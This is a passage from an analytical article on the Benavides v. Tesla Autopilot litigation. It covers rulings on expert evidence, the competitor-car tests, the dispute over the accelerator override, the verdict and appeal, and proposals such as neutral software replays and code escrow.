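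The opinion about the road had stronger technical support. Tesla had ruled out roads like this one in its manual. The car could determine its location, the road class and the speed limit, and its software already had a state in which steering assistance was unavailable. General Motors restricted its system to suitable roads. Tesla objected that GM's system needed tighter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but Bloom left that comparison to the jury.

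For the third opinion, Moore used the car's log and a video showing what the software had detected. The distances suggest there was room to stop. The claimants' other main expert, Mary Cummings, found that the software detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. In the layout Tesla's experts used for their tests, the parked Chevrolet Tahoe was about 42 metres beyond the sign. A car travelling at 62 mph needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Braking when the software detected the sign would have stopped it about 55 metres short of the Tahoe, and braking a second later would have stopped it about 27 metres short.

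This doesn't show that the 2019 software could have recognised a reason to brake. It wasn't designed to stop for signs, and McGee knew that. Moore thought the emergency system probably failed to react because of the Tahoe's sideways position, the darkness, the visual clutter and the car's speed, among other things. He never firmly said that the brakes should have come on. Bloom held that this didn't matter for a design claim, because the alleged defect was that Tesla had not designed the system to react. Under Florida's consumer-expectations test, the claimants also didn't have to identify another car that would have stopped.

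### Why Cummings could say what Moore could not

Bloom let Cummings testify that Tesla's training was inadequate, although she had excluded the same conclusion from Moore. Cummings pointed to McGee's testimony that he had received no training, and to Tesla's experts, who acknowledged that drivers mostly learned by trial and error. She also cited a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. Moore had talked to owners, but he didn't explain what they should have learned or how learning it would have reduced the risk.

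A simulation expert can fail in the same way. If she says that more night-time training images would have prevented the invented crash, she should be able to say which images, how many, and what happened when she retrained the network with them.

Bloom was more lenient than the judges in *Riley* and the Toyota litigation, who excluded experts for skipping important measurements or tests. She relied on decisions that allow engineers to testify from experience without testing. That approach seems fair for questions like whether a longer lockout would deter a driver, because nobody could rerun the driver's decision. It is less suitable when an expert has the software and makes a claim about what it would have done.

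Her order often leaves weaknesses in an expert's reasoning to the jury, a practice the 2023 amendment was meant to curb. Tesla could raise this on appeal, but appeals courts usually give trial judges considerable freedom in such rulings.

### Three phases of tests on other cars

Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested three rival cars from 2019: a Mercedes-Benz S560, a Subaru Legacy and a Volvo S60. Tesla wanted to show that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash. The tests covered forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, they came in three phases:

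| Phase | What the cars did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Daylight | Approached the back of a dummy car in their own lane at 25 mph | Excluded |
| 2. Night, warning only | Approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 mph, then swerved away | Admitted |
| 3. Night, warning and braking | A robot driver took each car towards a black Tahoe at McGee's speed, through a copy of the junction | Admitted |

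Tesla conceded that the third phase was a re-enactment, but said the first two only demonstrated the state of the technology. Bloom disagreed, because in every phase Tesla wanted the jury to infer that no car could have avoided this kind of crash. She therefore applied the substantial-similarity test to all three.

The first phase, a slow approach to the back of a car in daylight, differed too much from the real crash to meet the standard. In the crash, the Tesla was traveling at night, nearly 40 mph faster, and hit the side of a vehicle outside its lane. The two sides disagreed about whether drivers would expect Autopilot to avoid that kind of collision, and the first phase could not help the jury decide.

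The second phase used three targets: a dummy car, a 2010 Tahoe, and a Tahoe partly hidden by road signs. The human driver had to steer away at a cone about 141 feet from the target, or 1.6 seconds before impact. There was no stop sign or flashing light. Bloom admitted these tests because they matched the crash until a point by which a warning should already have sounded. The swerve therefore mattered little for testing warnings, though it would have invalidated a test of braking.

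For the third phase, Harrington's team parked the Tahoe at the angle given by Tesla's reconstruction and put up the road signs. They also matched the timing of the flashing red light to the crashed Tesla's camera video. The claimants still found differences, but Bloom considered them minor enough for the jury to weigh.

Even a perfect copy of the junction could not fully prove Tesla's claim. Three cars are a small sample of the 2019 market. If all three failed, that would be useful evidence of what was normal, but it wouldn't show what Tesla could have built or what its own software would have done with a different setting. It also wouldn't address the complaint that Autopilot should not have been available on that road.

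### What the accelerator switched off

Harrington ran every test with the cars' driver-assistance features off. Tesla said this matched the crash, because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The claimants said Autopilot was on and its safety functions were still working.

Both sides accepted much of the sequence. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee pressed the accelerator until the car reached 62 mph. Autopilot stays engaged to some degree until the accelerator is pressed more than 20% of the way, which he never did, and the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car showed a visual alert that its cruise control would not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot shut itself off with another visual alert, and the log recorded no reason.

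The remaining disagreement was whether the pedal had also switched off Autopilot's control of speed and the automatic emergency braking. Each side's reconstruction depended on the answer:

| If pressing the pedal had | Then the missing brake command suggests | And Harrington's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic braking | The driver's override, or a design that made overriding too easy | Match the crash in this respect |
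| Left automatic braking on | Software that detected obstacles and failed to act | Leave out functions that were working in the crash |

Bloom could not exclude the tests for differing from the crash, because the facts of the crash were in dispute. She planned to tell the jurors that the test cars had their driver assistance off and let them decide which features had been on in McGee's car. The jury heard Moore's opinion about the missing warning and braking for the same reason.

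The ruling was probably right on the evidence the judge had, but it left jurors to settle a technical question that an engineer might have tested. Moore worked from logs and video, and Harrington tested other companies' cars, but neither reran the Model S's own software with the pedal pressed and then released.

The dispute has continued on appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in its brief supporting Tesla that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car. This claim goes further than the facts both sides accepted, since the car was still steering and Autopilot was still partly engaged.

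### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the claimants. Compensatory damages were about $129 million, and Tesla owed about $43 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Its 71-page motion argued, among other things, that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). The statements were relevant to what drivers might expect. In 2016, for example, Musk said that the car would brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on. McGee didn't think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase, but the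 consumer-expectations test is based on what an ordinary consumer would expect.

Judge Bloom denied Tesla's motion on 20 February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found no new arguments in it and quotes her as saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

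Tesla mainly argued after the trial that McGee deserved all the blame and the car had no defect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that the features the claimants wanted were not standard in 2019, and that making companies pay for leaving them out will discourage them from offering any driver assistance. It also says the claimants identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash. This last point supports Tesla on the missing brake command, but it doesn't show that Tesla couldn't have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, since GM already had such a limit.

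The claimants replied in the trial court that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They noted that in 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. This is a strong reply to the claim that McGee's conduct was unforeseeable, especially as Tesla's system had recorded his 23 strikeouts. It is weaker on whether a different design would have kept his eyes on the road that night.

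The punitive damages may be easier for Tesla to reduce. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, argues that Florida law rules them out where a manufacturer followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in a case about another Autopilot crash. Judge Bloom had distinguished that case because it was at an earlier stage and had less evidence of what Tesla knew.

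Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The $200 million punitive award is already well under three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but if "net" means only Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million. The foundation would allow no more than a one-to-one ratio.

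Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over crash data it failed to produce. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) case page lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July 2026.

### How much of the case was about driving decisions?

The Chamber's brief lists three technologies that the claimants said were missing: a limit on where Autopilot worked, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Only the third concerns how the car drove. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* describes the first two as the major theories of defect and suggests, based on the verdict, that the jury accepted them.

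The claimants could support those two theories with the manual, the strikeout records and comparisons with other cars, without having to explain why a neural network had failed to react to a parked Tahoe. The verdict is therefore a useful precedent for claims about driver assistance, but much less useful for working out how to prove that a trained network made a bad driving decision. In a robotaxi case there would be no driver to monitor, although a claimant could still argue that the company had let the car operate in the wrong conditions.

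The Key Largo victims were bystanders, which also helped the plaintiffs. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing.

Tesla won an earlier trial that was more directly about the car's driving. *Molander v. Tesla*, a California state case, arose from a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one an eight-year-old boy, were seriously injured. The claimants said Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road. They relied partly on an internal Tesla safety analysis that listed incorrect steering commands as a potential problem.

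Tesla replied that the analysis concerned theoretical risks and didn't show a defect. It also said that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

That claim required proof that the software had issued a particular steering command, and Tesla disputed whether the software was even in control. In *Benavides*, both sides agreed that Autopilot was at least partly engaged. This suggests that inadequate limits on use are easier to prove than a bad command, but two trials are weak evidence. The juries also applied different theories of defect and didn't have to give reasons for their verdicts.

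Few other cases have produced a public answer. Fortune reports that suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Model X hit a highway barrier in California. In September 2026 it settled a case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had cleared that case for a jury trial and that the settlement terms are confidential. A settlement can be the best result for a family, but it leaves later claimants without a verdict on whose reconstruction was right.

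### Could the replay be neutral?

A judge could reduce these disputes by appointing an expert, which Rule 706 already allows. Both sides can question the court's expert and still call their own, and in a civil case the judge decides how they split the cost. In Key Largo, such an expert could have tried to settle the question about the accelerator by feeding the recorded drive to the same software twice, once with the pedal as McGee pressed it and once with it released. Both runs would have had to use the recorded speed, because releasing the pedal would otherwise also have slowed the car towards 45 mph.

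| Brakes or warning with the pedal pressed | Brakes or warning with the pedal released | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The pedal made no difference, because the software didn't treat the scene as an emergency |
| No | Yes | Pressing the pedal suppressed the response |
| Yes | Yes | Something differed on the road, such as the timing, the hardware or the software version |

The first result would have undermined Tesla's argument that the override explained the missing brake command, but supported its argument that the system was never designed for such a crash. The second would have supported Tesla on the override, though the claimants could still have called the override a dangerous design. Either result could have ended the experts' dispute about what the pedal did, without deciding the case.

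Judges seldom appoint their own experts, partly because of the cost and partly because jurors may defer to them too readily. It may also be hard to find someone who understands a carmaker's software but has never worked for the company or its opponents. Court-appointed experts might be most useful when many lawsuits share a question. In 1996 the federal judge handling thousands of breast-implant claims appointed four scientists to review whether the implants caused disease, and they reported two years later. A similar panel could study one software version involved in many crashes, but it would usually be excessive for a single injury.

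Another option is escrow, in which an independent body holds a copy of the software and releases it on agreed terms. After a serious crash, the company would deposit the exact software version, its settings, the tools to run it and the recorded sensor data. Both sides' experts could then use the same copy. Because many cars share a version, one deposit could serve many cases. To prevent copying, the experts might have to work on the escrow holder's machines. The holder might also need the same type of computer as the car uses, since the software could run differently on other hardware.

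Escrow would prevent a company from losing the files later, but only if the company deposited them early. A rule could tie the deadline to the report that companies must already send NHTSA within five days of learning of certain crashes. Escrow would not help if the car had never recorded its sensor data.

The easiest reform would be for both sides to agree on the tests in advance. Engineers often do this for physical evidence, because cutting open a failed part can destroy it. A plan for a replay could specify the software version, the range of conditions, the number of runs and what counts as a failure, and require each side to report every run. In *Benavides*, a plan could have required Harrington to test each car with its driver assistance both on and off, so that the jury had a result for whichever view of the accelerator it accepted.

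Such a plan would not stop a company from trying a hundred simulations in private and then proposing the version that suits it best, because federal rules generally protect the work of a consultant who won't testify. To counter this, the other side would need enough access to the software to propose its own tests. The plan should also allow extra runs when something unexpected turns up, as long as the experts say which runs they added and why.

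In English courts, a judge can order the experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In *Benavides*, the list of disputed points might have started with the accelerator, and the experts could have designed a test for it before the trial.
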